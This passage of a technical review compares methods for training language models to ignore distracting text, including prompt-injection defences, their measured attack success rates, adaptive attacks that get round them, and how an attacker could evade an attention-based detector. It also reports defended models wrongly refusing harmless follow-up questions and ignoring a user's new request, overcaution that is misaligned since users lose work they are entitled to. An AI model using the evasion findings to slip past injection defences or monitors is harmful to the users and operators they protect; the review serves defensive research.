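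*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows why influence should be measured from the model's output. Its experiment replaced three internal components of a model and measured how far each replacement moved an internal signal toward a different answer. The three shifts were within 12% of one another, but their effects on the model's preference between answers differed more than sevenfold.

These tests could show whether an attention penalty works as intended. A developer would train one model with the penalty and another with distractor augmentation alone, then measure how much each model's answer probabilities change when neutral text replaces the distractor. If the penalised model attends less to the distractor but its probabilities change as much as the other model's, the penalty has altered the attention weights without reducing the distractor's influence.

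## Whether the training carries over to new distractors and hidden instructions

The labels for an attention penalty usually come from the program that inserts the distractors. If that program always puts them in the same place or builds them from the same words, a model can learn to recognise those patterns instead of judging what is relevant to the question. It will then handle distractors from the same program well and others badly. This problem has appeared repeatedly in experiments with distractor augmentation and with defences against prompt injection. There seems to be no published test of whether training with an attention penalty improves a model's answers on new kinds of distractors.

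### What can change between training and use

A new distractor can differ from the training distractors in at least five ways, and each can expose a different shortcut.

| What changes | In training | In use | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distractor always comes last | Distractor comes first | Ignore the last sentence |
| Number | One to five distractors | Forty distractors | Leave a little attention on each |
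| Similarity to the question | Text on another subject | Text about the same people | Ignore whatever is off topic |
| Task | One question per input | A conversation with several requests | Answer only the first request |
| Intent | Text that happens to be irrelevant | An instruction written to take over the model | Ignore familiar attack wording |

An attention penalty doesn't discourage these shortcuts, because it falls whenever the model stops attending to the inserted tokens, however the model recognised them. For example, if the distractor always comes last, the model can lower both the penalty and the task loss by ignoring the last sentence. The penalty might even strengthen this habit, because it reduces attention to every inserted distractor, including those that never affected the answer, while the task loss acts only on distractors that do some harm.

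That is an inference from how the penalty works. Only one penalty experiment, by Xing and Gulla, used unfamiliar distractors. It used fixed pairs of common-word and rare-word sentences, and it measured attention instead of the quality of the replies. The evidence about replies comes from other kinds of training.

### Why retraining on AddSent failed

Jia and Liang's AddSent test adds a sentence that resembles the question but contains a fake answer. A model they retrained on such sentences did well on AddSent but not on a version that put the sentence first and used different fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) attributes the failure to the training data, where the added sentence always came last and its fake answer came from a fixed list, with "Chicago" used for any place. A model could learn that the last sentence never contains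 the answer and that certain answers are always wrong.

Their alternative, AddSentDiverse, inserts the sentence at a random position and draws the fake answer from all the training-data answers of the same type. They retrained one of the best reading-comprehension systems of the time with distractors in 20% of the training examples. This is distractor augmentation, with no penalty on attention. The table gives F1 scores.

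| Training data | No distractor | Distractor last (AddSent) | Distractor first | Random position | First, other fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Training on AddSent nearly doubled the score on AddSent, but most of that gain disappeared when the distractor sentence was in a different position. On the last three tests, training on varied distractors scored an average of 24.22 points higher than training on AddSent. It scored 2.6 points lower on AddSent, where the shortcuts still worked.

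Training with the distractor in a fixed position hurt transfer more than training with a fixed list of fake answers. When Wang and Bansal always inserted the distractor first in training, the model scored 79.8 with distractors in that position and 60.2 with distractors at the end. Random placement in training gave 77.4 and 76.3 on the same two tests. Keeping the fixed list of fake answers lowered the score by only 3.4 points on the test with other fake answers.

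The retrained model still scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on questions without distractors. Wang and Bansal suspected that antonyms were the cause, because AddSent uses them to alter the question and the word vectors of that period did not separate opposites well. They gave the model extra inputs that mark synonyms and antonyms, and its AddSent score rose to 78.9. The same inputs added only about two points to a model trained without distractors, which had seen few examples where they were useful. A third of the final model's errors on AddSent were answers taken from the distractor, and nearly two thirds were on questions it also got wrong without the distractor.

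All these tests use distractors made from an altered question and a fake answer, so they show that the training transfers to new positions and wordings, but not that the model would ignore an unrelated chat history or a stray number in an arithmetic problem. Xing and Gulla also inserted their training distractors at random positions, which should keep a penalised model from learning the simplest shortcut based on position, but nobody has checked this on the model's answers.

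### More distractors and longer problems

GSM-DC, a benchmark by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, controls the number of distractors and guarantees that they are irrelevant. A program builds each arithmetic problem in four steps:

1. Generate a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow leads to a quantity calculated from it.
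2. Pick the chain of calculations that leads to the answer.
3. Add other quantities, which may depend on the chain but never feed into it.
4. Turn every quantity into a sentence from a template, shuffle the sentences and ask for the last quantity in the chain.

In one problem, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, and Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The question is how many Zion Markets Science Park has, and the answer is four. The distractor is that the Arts Campus has two more Seafood City Supermarkets than Science Park has Zion Markets. It is on topic and mentions the quantity in question, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

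Models without this training struggle with distractors of this kind. On five-step problems, xAI's Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of its solutions with one distractor, but only 19% with fifteen. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the share fell from 26% to 2%.

Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. They compared training sets with different numbers of distractors, again without penalizing attention to them. For a two-step problem, "few" means up to two distractors and "many" means at least five. The table gives the percentage of solutions with every step right.

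| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Few | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Moderate number | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

Training with many distractors removed most of the harm they caused on problems of familiar length, without lowering accuracy on problems that had none. The benefit also carried over to problems with few distractors. The model trained with many distractors solved 78.4% of problems with few and 76.3% of problems with many, while the model trained with few solved 67.2% and 60.6%, respectively.

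The problems the paper calls out of distribution require longer calculations than the training problems, but their distractors come from the same templates. They also leave less room for distractors, because the program limits the size of the graph and a longer chain uses up more of it. Distractors lower the score of the model trained without them by 46 points on the shorter problems but only 4 on the longer ones, so most failures on the longer problems have little to do with distraction.

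Training with a small or moderate number of distractors made the model worse on long problems than training with none, and about 13 to 15 points worse on short problems without distractors. It is unclear why a few distractors would do this when many do not. The paper reports only one result for each training set, so chance differences between training runs could partly explain it. Problems with many distractors are also longer, so the best model, which was trained on them, read more text in training, and this may have helped.

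Because the mixed set did worse than the set with many distractors, Yang and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than variety. But the mixed set varied only the number of distractors. Wang and Bansal varied the features that made the distractors recognizable, so this finding does not contradict their result.

Work on questions that need facts from two documents also suggests that training on hard distractors helps with easier ones. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) generated misleading documents for the HotpotQA dataset so that a model could no longer find the answer by looking for a single matching passage. The survey *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022) reports that training on these documents also improved results with the dataset's original distractors.

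Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, tested the effect of the number of distractors more directly. They trained six small network designs from scratch, without an attention penalty, to answer questions such as whether a grid contains a red "d". The grid held one to five other objects in training and forty in the hardest test. All six designs reached at least 94% accuracy on the training data.

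Only two designs did very well with many more distractors. Both use cross-attention, in which queries from one part of the network attend to a separately processed grid. The design closest to a language model puts the question and the grid in one sequence. It handled ten distractors to some extent, but its accuracy fell markedly between ten and twenty. Larger and deeper versions did better, so the weakness may be smaller in a full-sized language model.

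An attention penalty could have a similar problem because tokens compete in the softmax. Suppose training lowers a head's total attention on five distractors to 1%, where the log penalty has almost no gradient left. Forty distractors with the same scores would together receive 7.5%, and a thousand would receive 67%. Developers who expect long inputs should therefore include some with many distractors in training.

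### Text that the next question needs

Whether a passage is a distractor depends on the question. Suppose a user pastes in the soap problem and asks what Maria spends on soap, then asks how often her neighbour buys shampoo. The sentence about the neighbour is irrelevant to the first question but contains the answer to the second.

A penalty can lower an attention score by changing either the query or the key. The query comes from the question, so a change to it can be specific to that question. The key comes from the passage, and in most text-generating models it is the same whatever question follows. If training makes the passage's keys a poor match for queries in general, the model will also have trouble finding the passage when a question does need it.

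Randomly inserted distractors may encourage this. A paragraph about shampoo in a document on tax law stands out, so the model can represent it as foreign text before reading any question. If every training example has only one question, nothing in the training discourages the model from doing so. One remedy would be to add a second question about the inserted paragraph and set the paragraph's mask to zero for attention from that question and its answer.

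No experiment appears to have tested a penalised model in this way, although Xing and Gulla's penalty lowered attention to the original earlier messages as well as the inserted ones. The nearest evidence comes from SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions hidden in data but has no attention penalty. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 conversations with three unrelated requests each, one of which came with a piece of data to work on. When the data came with the first request, Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign completed 71% of the second requests and 82% of the third. Without the defence, it completed at least 97% throughout.

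In one transcript, a model trained with SecAlign ignored a user's new question. The model had written a Thai recipe, and the user then asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie. The model replied "Now, let's get back to cooking" and went on with the recipe. SecAlign's training examples each had only one request, so a later request resembled the text that the model had learned to ignore.

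### Hidden instructions

In prompt injection, an attacker writes the inserted text and may hide it inside text the model needs, such as an email it has to summarise. A penalty on attention to the whole email would suppress the content the model needs along with the attack.

Most training against injection uses labelled examples of attacks, so a model can learn what the examples have in common instead of which instructions it should follow. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting two harmless questions in one prompt. They compared undefended models with versions fine-tuned using SecAlign and StruQ, a related defence. The table shows how often the models rejected questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

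| Model | First question rejected | Second question rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The researchers attribute the difference to training data in which attacks tend to come late in the prompt. Part of it may follow from the defences' purpose, since they train a model to ignore things like a second request after the first. That would not explain why adding a single word that is common in attacks to a harmless prompt increased false refusals by up to 50%, while other technical terms of similar length did not have this effect. Accuracy also fell by up to 40% on subjects missing from the defences' training data.

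In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples, none of them attacks, to follow the developer's instructions and treat the user's text as data. The model then resisted 90% of one set of attacks, up from 10%. But when the researchers swapped the developer's text with the user's, the output hardly changed, because the model had learned which kinds of tasks to carry out regardless of who asked for them.

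Adding swapped examples to the training data fixed this, and resistance to another set of attacks rose from 33% to 96%. The researchers then found that the model had learned a second shortcut, giving special status only to text near the start of the input. As a result, accuracy on one test fell from 100% to below 50% when they put a few harmless general sentences before the developer's main instruction. More augmentation also reduced this problem.

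Wang and colleagues argue that such repairs could continue indefinitely, because the usual prompt format gives the model only a weak signal of who wrote what. They propose a stronger signal, a gap in the position numbers between the developer's text and the user's. An attention penalty on distractors has the same weakness to a greater degree, because the model never receives the distractor mask and must identify distractors from the text alone.

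LLMON gives the model a strong signal by naming the instruction to carry out in a marked block. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* reports results for two of IBM's Granite 4.1 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on data that included competing instructions and 130,000 examples of injection. The comparison models used the usual chat format. On a benchmark of attacks hidden in text, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.1% for the smaller model and from 96.3% to 0.02% for the larger. For attacks hidden in tool results, it fell from 99.2% to 5.6% for the smaller model and from 52.8% to 3.1% for the larger.

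IBM's own security team succeeded more often, with indirect attacks working about 15% of the time against the smaller LLMON model and about 20% against the larger. Against the smaller model, roughly 10% of attacks similar to the training data succeeded, compared with 21% of less familiar ones, so the training only partly carried over to new attacks. Most attacks still worked when the attacker was the user, which is unsurprising because the marked block then names the attacker's own instruction.

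LLMON's training has no attention term, yet attention to distractors was much lower after it. At layer 28 of the smaller model, distractors received 6% of the measured attention, compared with 35% in the chat-format model. The researchers don't claim that this difference caused the model's resistance to distractors, only that the two are correlated. The chat-format model was trained on matching examples, but the researchers didn't test an LLMON model trained without distractors, so it is unclear how much practice with distractors contributed.

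### Attention gates that depend on trust

Shilov and colleagues change attention directly. Their defence, also called Heads of Security, sorts the input into three groups: trusted text such as the user's request, untrusted text such as web pages, and the tokens that format the conversation. Each attention head has a learned gate for each pair of querying and attended groups. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the exponential of the attention score before the softmax divides by the total. In the four-token example, a gate of 0.1 on the distractor and 1 on everything else would cut the distractor's weight from 0.29 to 0.04 and raise the evidence's from 0.47 to 0.64.

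Training adjusts only the gates, which are 46,080 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B and 18,432 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The loss favours responses that follow the user's request over those that follow the injected instruction. It includes no penalty on attention, so each head can end up attending to untrusted text less, as much as before, or more.

To test the defence, the researchers trained another model to write attacks against particular targets and tried the attacks on 100 new goals. The table gives the highest success rate any of these attackers reached.

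| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 100% | 82% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The first row gives the paper's headline figures. With less reasoning, the gated GPT-OSS model was considerably easier to attack, though still much harder than the other two versions. Even the 10% may understate the risk, because the most successful attacker in that test had trained against SecAlign. The one that trained against the gates succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. In a separate test in which the attacker could use the model's internals, the gates did not prevent attacks, but reaching a 50% success rate took about three times as much computing as it did against the other versions.

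The gates mostly preserved ordinary performance. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 68.3% on MMLU-Pro without a defence, 67.2% with gates and 59.4% with SecAlign. For Llama-3.3-70B, the scores were 56.3%, 54.8% and 16.1%. SecAlign often made the Llama model answer one of the worked examples instead of the final question. Both defences used the same training examples, so the researchers conclude that changing only the gates left the model less room to learn shortcuts. But on AgentDyn, a test of tasks that involve tools, the gates lowered Llama's completion rate without any attack from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%.

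The most useful result for attention penalties is that the learned gates let the model complete more tasks than a single gate shared by all heads, at a similar rate of successful attacks. With the learned gates, GPT-OSS-20B completed 59.6% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, another test with tools, and 1.1% of attacks succeeded. With a shared gate that cut the unnormalised weight of untrusted text to about a tenth, it completed 50.8% of tasks, and 1.5% of attacks succeeded. With the strongest shared gate, which cut the weight to about 4%, it completed only 22.6% of tasks on AgentDojo and 2.7% on AgentDyn.

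A penalty averaged over all heads also pushes every head to attend less to the penalised text, though the task loss can counteract this in heads where that attention is useful. The gates suggest that such heads exist. Most gates learned to reduce attention to untrusted text, but a minority learned to increase it, and these seem to help the model notice attacks. In a test with emails, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11.0% of injected instructions without gates, 28.2% with only that minority active, and 3.1% with all the gates active, though the full defence also made the model less likely to obey an attack.

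Shilov and colleagues' method avoids part of the transfer problem because the software that assembles the input marks every token as trusted or untrusted while the model is in use. The model doesn't have to work out which text is suspect. No such label exists for relevance, so this kind of gating can't replace a penalty meant to teach a model to ignore ordinary distractors.

### Using attention to detect attacks

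An injected instruction tends to draw some heads' attention away from the user's request, so a detector can also use large shifts in attention to flag possible injections. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested such a detector on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, because running it on Gemini would have taken too much computing.

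The detector caught 87% of the attacks from one automated method and 69% from another, but it also wrongly flagged 10% of harmless emails. If one email in a thousand contained an attack, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. With a stricter threshold, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks, especially those from the second method. A separate classifier that reads the text did better, with high detection rates and no false alarms in the test.

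The attackers in this test were trying to fool the model, not the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for instructions that the model obeys without a large shift in attention. An attention penalty might make such instructions easier to find, because training can produce a model that relies on words it barely attends to, as Pruthi and colleagues' experiments showed. A detector that monitors attention would miss the influence of those words.

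Other defences in the same report did much worse once the attacker took them into account. One of them, spotlighting, marks the untrusted text in the prompt. Three automated attacks on Gemini 2.0 with this defence succeeded 18%, 13% and 75% of the time when the attacker ignored the defence, and 82%, 65% and 82% of the time after the attacker adapted to it.

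## Training against distraction without an attention term

Developers can also train a model to resist distraction without adding an attention term to the loss. Some methods train the model to give the same answer with and without distractors. Others alter or delete irrelevant tokens in the input, or change the training step itself. These methods generally outperform ordinary training on the same data, but the extra gain is often small or comes mostly from one kind of task. No published study appears to compare any of them with an attention penalty.

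### How distracting images reach the answer

A model can identify the relevant part of its input and still answer wrongly because of the rest. *Back to the Question* tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by adding up to five irrelevant images to questions about a single image. One set of questions, from CLEVR, asked about the sizes of objects in computer-generated scenes. With five distractors, the model picked out the relevant image 99.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 36.4%, from 70.7% without distractors, again counting only answers that held under every rotation of the options. Removing every image except the one the model had picked brought accuracy back to 70.3%.

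Telling the model which image was relevant, while leaving the distractors in place, raised accuracy on CLEVR only to 53.0%. Across five benchmarks, it lowered average accuracy from 51.4% to 45.6%. The prompt that named the image also used different wording for the answer instructions, which may explain part of the drop. Some other models have more trouble identifying the relevant image. LLaVA-OneVision-7B picked the right one out of six only 26–34% of the time.

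The researchers then measured Qwen's attention. More than 90% of the attention from the final position went to text. With five distractors, the share going to images rose only from 3.6% to 5.1%, averaged over layers. The share of attention from the question's tokens to images stayed at 10–15% regardless of the number of distractors, but the relevant image's portion of this fell from 57–66% with one distractor to 23–39% with five.

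These figures suggest that distractors first affect the question's tokens, which then affect the final position. The knockouts support this, since blocking the final position's attention to the distractors repaired almost no errors. Blocking attention to the distractors from all the later text repaired 47% of errors in the middle layers (9–17), but only 19% in layers 0–8 and 7% in layers 18–27.

An earlier remedy for models that take several images as input restricts attention between the images. When the researchers applied such a block in layers 9–17, it corrected only 10% of the errors and made 57% of the previously correct answers wrong. The question's tokens can still attend to the distractors under this block. The block also stops every image from attending to the start of the input, where the attention sink is, so some of the damage may have little to do with distraction.

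### Matching answers with and without distractors

Knockouts work only on marked distractors, so the remedy in *Back to the Question* is to train the model to give similar answers whether or not distractors are present:

L = L_task + (λ/4) Σ_N D(p₀‖p_N), for N = 1, 2, 4 and 8

Here p_N is the model's probability distribution over the answer options with N distractors, p₀ is its distribution without any, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training treats p₀ as fixed, so this term moves p_N toward p₀ and not the reverse.

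In the earlier example, a distractor changed a model's probabilities for three options from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The gradient of D on the options' logits is the difference between the two distributions, which is −0.2, +0.2 and 0. Training on D therefore raises the first logit, lowers the second and leaves the third alone, which reverses the distractor's effect. If the first option is correct, the task loss has gradients of −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, so training on it also lowers the third logit, even though the distractor did not change that option's probability.

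The two terms can also conflict when a distractor makes the correct answer more likely, because the matching term lowers that answer's probability while the task loss raises it. If the model is equally wrong with and without distractors, the matching term is zero and only the task loss corrects the mistake.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,708 questions from thirteen datasets, none of which supplied test questions. Each question appeared with zero, one, two, four and eight distractors. These came from the same dataset as the relevant image, so the model could not reject them by style alone. The table shows average accuracy on the five test benchmarks. The control used augmentation alone, training on the same examples with λ set to 0.

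| Training | No distractors | Five distractors | Loss from distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 51.4 | 19.3 |
| Augmentation alone | 72.0 | 64.1 | 7.9 |
| Augmentation and matching, λ = 0.1 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 9.9 |
| Augmentation and matching, λ = 0.5 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 8.2 |
| Augmentation and matching, λ = 1 | 74.8 | 67.0 | 7.8 |
| Augmentation and matching, λ = 2 | 73.5 | 65.2 | 8.3 |

With five distractors, training with λ = 1 raised accuracy by about 16 points, 12.7 of which came from augmentation alone. The matching term added 2.9 points, but it also added 2.8 when there were no distractors, so distractors lowered accuracy by almost the same amount with and without the term. The term made the model more accurate in general, but this is weak evidence that it made the model harder to distract.

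More than half of the 2.9 points comes from MIMIC, a counting benchmark on which augmentation alone lowered accuracy. With five distractors, accuracy on MIMIC was 62.7% before training, 55.3% after augmentation alone and 64.6% with the matching term. On CV-Bench, which tests spatial judgement and counting, the term lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 64.9%. The value of 67.0 may also be slightly inflated, because λ = 1 was the best of four settings on the test benchmarks themselves.

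The trained model also scored 15.4–16.8 points higher than the original when the prompt named the relevant image, so the training did more than help it find that image. This test included only the original model and the one trained with the matching term, so augmentation may again account for most of the gain.

### Matching a long document to its relevant part

An earlier method compares the model's internal vectors instead of its answers. In *Reducing Distraction in Long-Context Language Models by Focused Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on pairs of inputs. One input contained a question, its answer and a long document. The other was the same, except that placeholders replaced everything in the document outside the relevant passages. A search model or human evidence labels identified those passages.

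The loss adds two terms with equal weight. One is the ordinary next-token loss on both inputs. The other is a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for giving matching inputs similar vectors and other inputs different ones:

−log [exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ′)/τ)]

The vector hᵢ comes from the last token of full input i, and hᵢ′ comes from the last token of its shortened version. The function sim is cosine similarity, the sum covers the shortened inputs in the same batch, and τ is a learned temperature. A second term has the same form, with the full and shortened inputs swapped.

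This loss has a shortcut. Both inputs in a pair end with the same question and answer, while other pairs in the batch usually have different ones, so the model can match the vectors by representing the question and answer. The rest of the document may still affect the model.

The researchers tested the parts of the method separately on Qasper, which has questions about research papers, and on questions from Google searches. Each Google question came with 50 documents, only one of which contained the answer.

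| Training | Qasper (F1) | Search questions (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 48.65 | 40.0 |
| Full and shortened documents | 59.53 | 39.0 |
| Full and shortened documents, contrastive loss | 59.62 | 43.4 |

On Qasper, nearly all the improvement came from training on shortened documents as well as full ones. The contrastive loss added 0.09 points on Qasper and 4.4 points on the search questions, where 4.4 points is 22 more correct answers out of 500. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss helped more on the search questions because the distractors were completely unrelated, but many were probably on topic, since they had found those documents by searching for the question.

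The quality of the evidence labels mattered more than the contrastive loss. The Qasper result of 59.62 depends on human labels, while the best result with passages from the search model was 51.31. A developer who inserts the distractor would not need human labels, because they already have the original document without it.

### Finding irrelevant tokens with gradients

When training data already contains irrelevant text, no version without that text is available. Two methods use gradients to find the irrelevant text. The gradient on a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input, measures how much a small change to that vector would change the loss.

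Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective*, treat tokens with small gradients as noise. Their method, context denoising training, has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss on each token's embedding eᵢ, keeping the model's parameters fixed.
2. If the length of gᵢ is below the average for the input, replace eᵢ with eᵢ − ηβgᵢ, where η is the learning rate and β sets the strength of the change. Leave the other embeddings as they are.
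3. Train the model with the ordinary loss on the altered input.

The method needs only target outputs, not relevance labels. Its second step subtracts a gradient, which is the standard way to reduce a loss. The step therefore changes the irrelevant tokens slightly in the direction that makes the target output more likely, rather than erasing them. With the main settings, η = 0.00001 and β = 5, the change is 0.00005 times the gradient.

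A small gradient is also a poor sign of a harmful distractor, because text that strongly affects the answer should have a large gradient. In the researchers' test, a model has to work out where an apple was before Mary dropped it, and the misleading sentences include one about Daniel picking up a football. The researchers classify such sentences, along with the evidence, as "critical tokens". Their method therefore mainly alters text that already has little effect, and may leave the most distracting sentences unchanged.

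The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same source data. The scores are for the five categories of LongBench-E, a set of tasks with long inputs.

| Category | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Context denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 48.58 | 49.23 | 50.11 |
| Questions on several documents | 45.19 | 44.86 | 46.04 |
| Summaries | 30.30 | 30.39 | 30.34 |
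| Tasks with worked examples | 61.73 | 61.96 | 62.49 |
| Code | 57.26 | 57.14 | 65.64 |
| Average | 48.61 | 48.72 | 50.92 |

Code accounts for more than three quarters of the 2.2-point advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, and the other four categories improved by an average of 0.6 points. BABILong is a better test of distraction because it hides short facts in long irrelevant narratives. The average BABILong score was 43.3 with context denoising and 41.5 with ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the same change to randomly chosen tokens would show how much of these gains depends on picking the irrelevant ones.

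Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, look for tokens that affect a small model (the student) much more than a larger one (the teacher). Their method, LeaF, starts from problems that the teacher solves and the student does not:

1. Measure each token's gradient in both models and rescale each model's values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Subtract the student's value from the teacher's, and mark the tokens with the lowest results. A token with 0.1 in the teacher and 0.9 in the student, for example, has a difference of −0.8.
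3. Delete one continuous run of marked tokens at a time, and keep the shortened problem if both models then solve it.
4. Train the student to match the teacher's output on the original and shortened problems.

The loss in the last step is

L = λD(p_T(y|X)‖p_S(y|X)) + (1 − λ)D(p_T(y|X∖A)‖p_S(y|X∖A))

where X is the original problem, A is the deleted text, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the output y. In each term, the two models read the same input. Only the first term trains the student with the suspect text present, and ordinary distillation, which trains a student to match a teacher's output, includes that term too. The second term gives the student practice on problems without the text, which is useful but doesn't directly teach it to ignore the text.

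LeaF still did better than ordinary distillation. The students were Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Deleting text from the problems raised their average scores on three mathematics tests by 1.4 to 1.7 points. Also deleting text from earlier parts of the written solution increased the gains to 1.7–2.9 points. Gains on three programming tests were similar.

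Which tokens are removed seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues removed the same number of random tokens, accuracy was lower than with ordinary distillation on two of the three mathematics tests and only slightly higher on the third. But none of the six tests adds distractors to its problems, so the results don't show whether the students became harder to distract.

The paper also reports that deleting the marked tokens, without further training, raised accuracy by over 20% on mathematics training problems. The student had failed all of these problems beforehand, so no change to the wording could have lowered its accuracy. A comparison with random deletions on the same problems would show how much of the gain came from removing the marked tokens in particular.

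### Temporary parameters during fine-tuning

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *FocuSFT*, don't try to identify irrelevant tokens at all. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning on long inputs teaches models little about using the relevant text, because so much attention goes to the attention sink. Their remedy adds small temporary matrices to the feed-forward networks in 10 of the model's 28 layers. For each batch of training examples, it works as follows:

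1. Set the effect of the temporary matrices to zero.
2. Update only these matrices, twice, to make the target response more likely.
3. With the updated matrices in place, compute the ordinary loss and update the main parameters.
4. Discard the temporary matrices.

The second step repeats the update φ ← φ − η∇L(θ, φ), where θ stands for the main parameters and φ for the temporary ones. The third step holds φ fixed and reduces L(θ, φ). Unlike Yuan and colleagues' test-time training, this method adds no computation when the model is in use.

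Pei and colleagues also changed which tokens can attend to which during training. Normally only the first few tokens are visible to nearly all the others, which is why they tend to become attention sinks. In their version, all the tokens before the response, such as those in instructions and tool results, can attend to one another in both directions. The trained model uses the normal arrangement when it answers.

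The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 conversations involving tools, each up to 4,096 tokens long. The table shows accuracy on BABILong at four input lengths, with the two changes separated.

| Training | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Temporary parameters | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
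| Both | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the temporary parameters. Two-way attention lowered accuracy when used alone, and adding it to the temporary parameters raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8 points. The researchers explain the method's gain by a large change in attention. On one training conversation, the sink's share of attention fell from 30.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.06% with both changes, and the share on instructions and tool results rose from 13.5% to 41.4%. But they attribute the sink's disappearance to two-way attention, which did little for accuracy, and they measured attention under the training arrangement, which the model doesn't use when it answers.

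Another possible explanation is that the temporary parameters learn the easy parts of each response before the main parameters train on it. The main parameters would then learn more from the parts that are hard to predict. Pei and colleagues tested one model family, and the results varied by task. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 37% to 67% on questions about the order of events but fell from 57% to 52% on questions that need only one fact.

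### Labels, cost and transfer compared with a penalty

The methods need different information and add different amounts of computing to training.

| Method | Information needed | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention penalty | Positions of the distractors | Reading attention weights |
| *Back to the Question* | The input without distractors | Running the model on that input |
| Wu and colleagues | Human evidence labels or a search model | Running the model on a shortened input |
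| Tang and colleagues | Target outputs | One more forward and backward pass |
| Guo and colleagues | A stronger teacher model | Gradients from both models and the teacher's outputs |
| Pei and colleagues | Target outputs | 1.71 times the training time |

If the developer inserts the distractors, the first two methods use information the developer already has. Answer matching runs the model twice for each distracted input, once with the distractors and once without, but it needs only the outputs, so it works with fused attention kernels. An attention penalty needs one run, but it also needs some way to recover the attention weights. Tang and colleagues had this problem when they tried to find irrelevant tokens from attention weights and their gradients. Even with eight processors of 92 gigabytes each, they could not handle more than 12,000 tokens, so they switched to gradients on the embeddings.

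None of these methods rewards low attention, so none encourages the model to move a distractor's influence to another route. Answer matching is the most direct, because its extra term falls only when the answers with and without distractors become more alike, whatever route the influence takes. But a model that ignored all the images would give the same answers with and without distractors, so the task loss has to prevent that. The term as described also works only for multiple-choice questions. For written answers, a developer could compare the next-token probabilities at each position of the target answer.

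Evidence of transfer is strongest for answer matching and FocuSFT. In both cases, the test questions came from different sources than the training data, and FocuSFT's gains persisted at eight times the training length. But *Back to the Question* used randomly chosen images as distractors in both training and testing, and its tests included no more of them than its training did. Augmentation alone also transferred to the new benchmarks, so most of the transfer can't be attributed to the matching term. None of the five papers tests hidden instructions.

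*Back to the Question* also has the closest thing to a direct comparison with a penalty. The researchers trained the same model on the same examples with a mask that blocked attention between images in layers 14–27, and kept the mask in place during testing. Accuracy with five distractors was 63.0%, compared with 64.1% for augmentation alone and 67.0% with answer matching. However, a mask blocks attention rather than penalizing it, and this one still let the question's tokens attend to the distractors, which a penalty could discourage.

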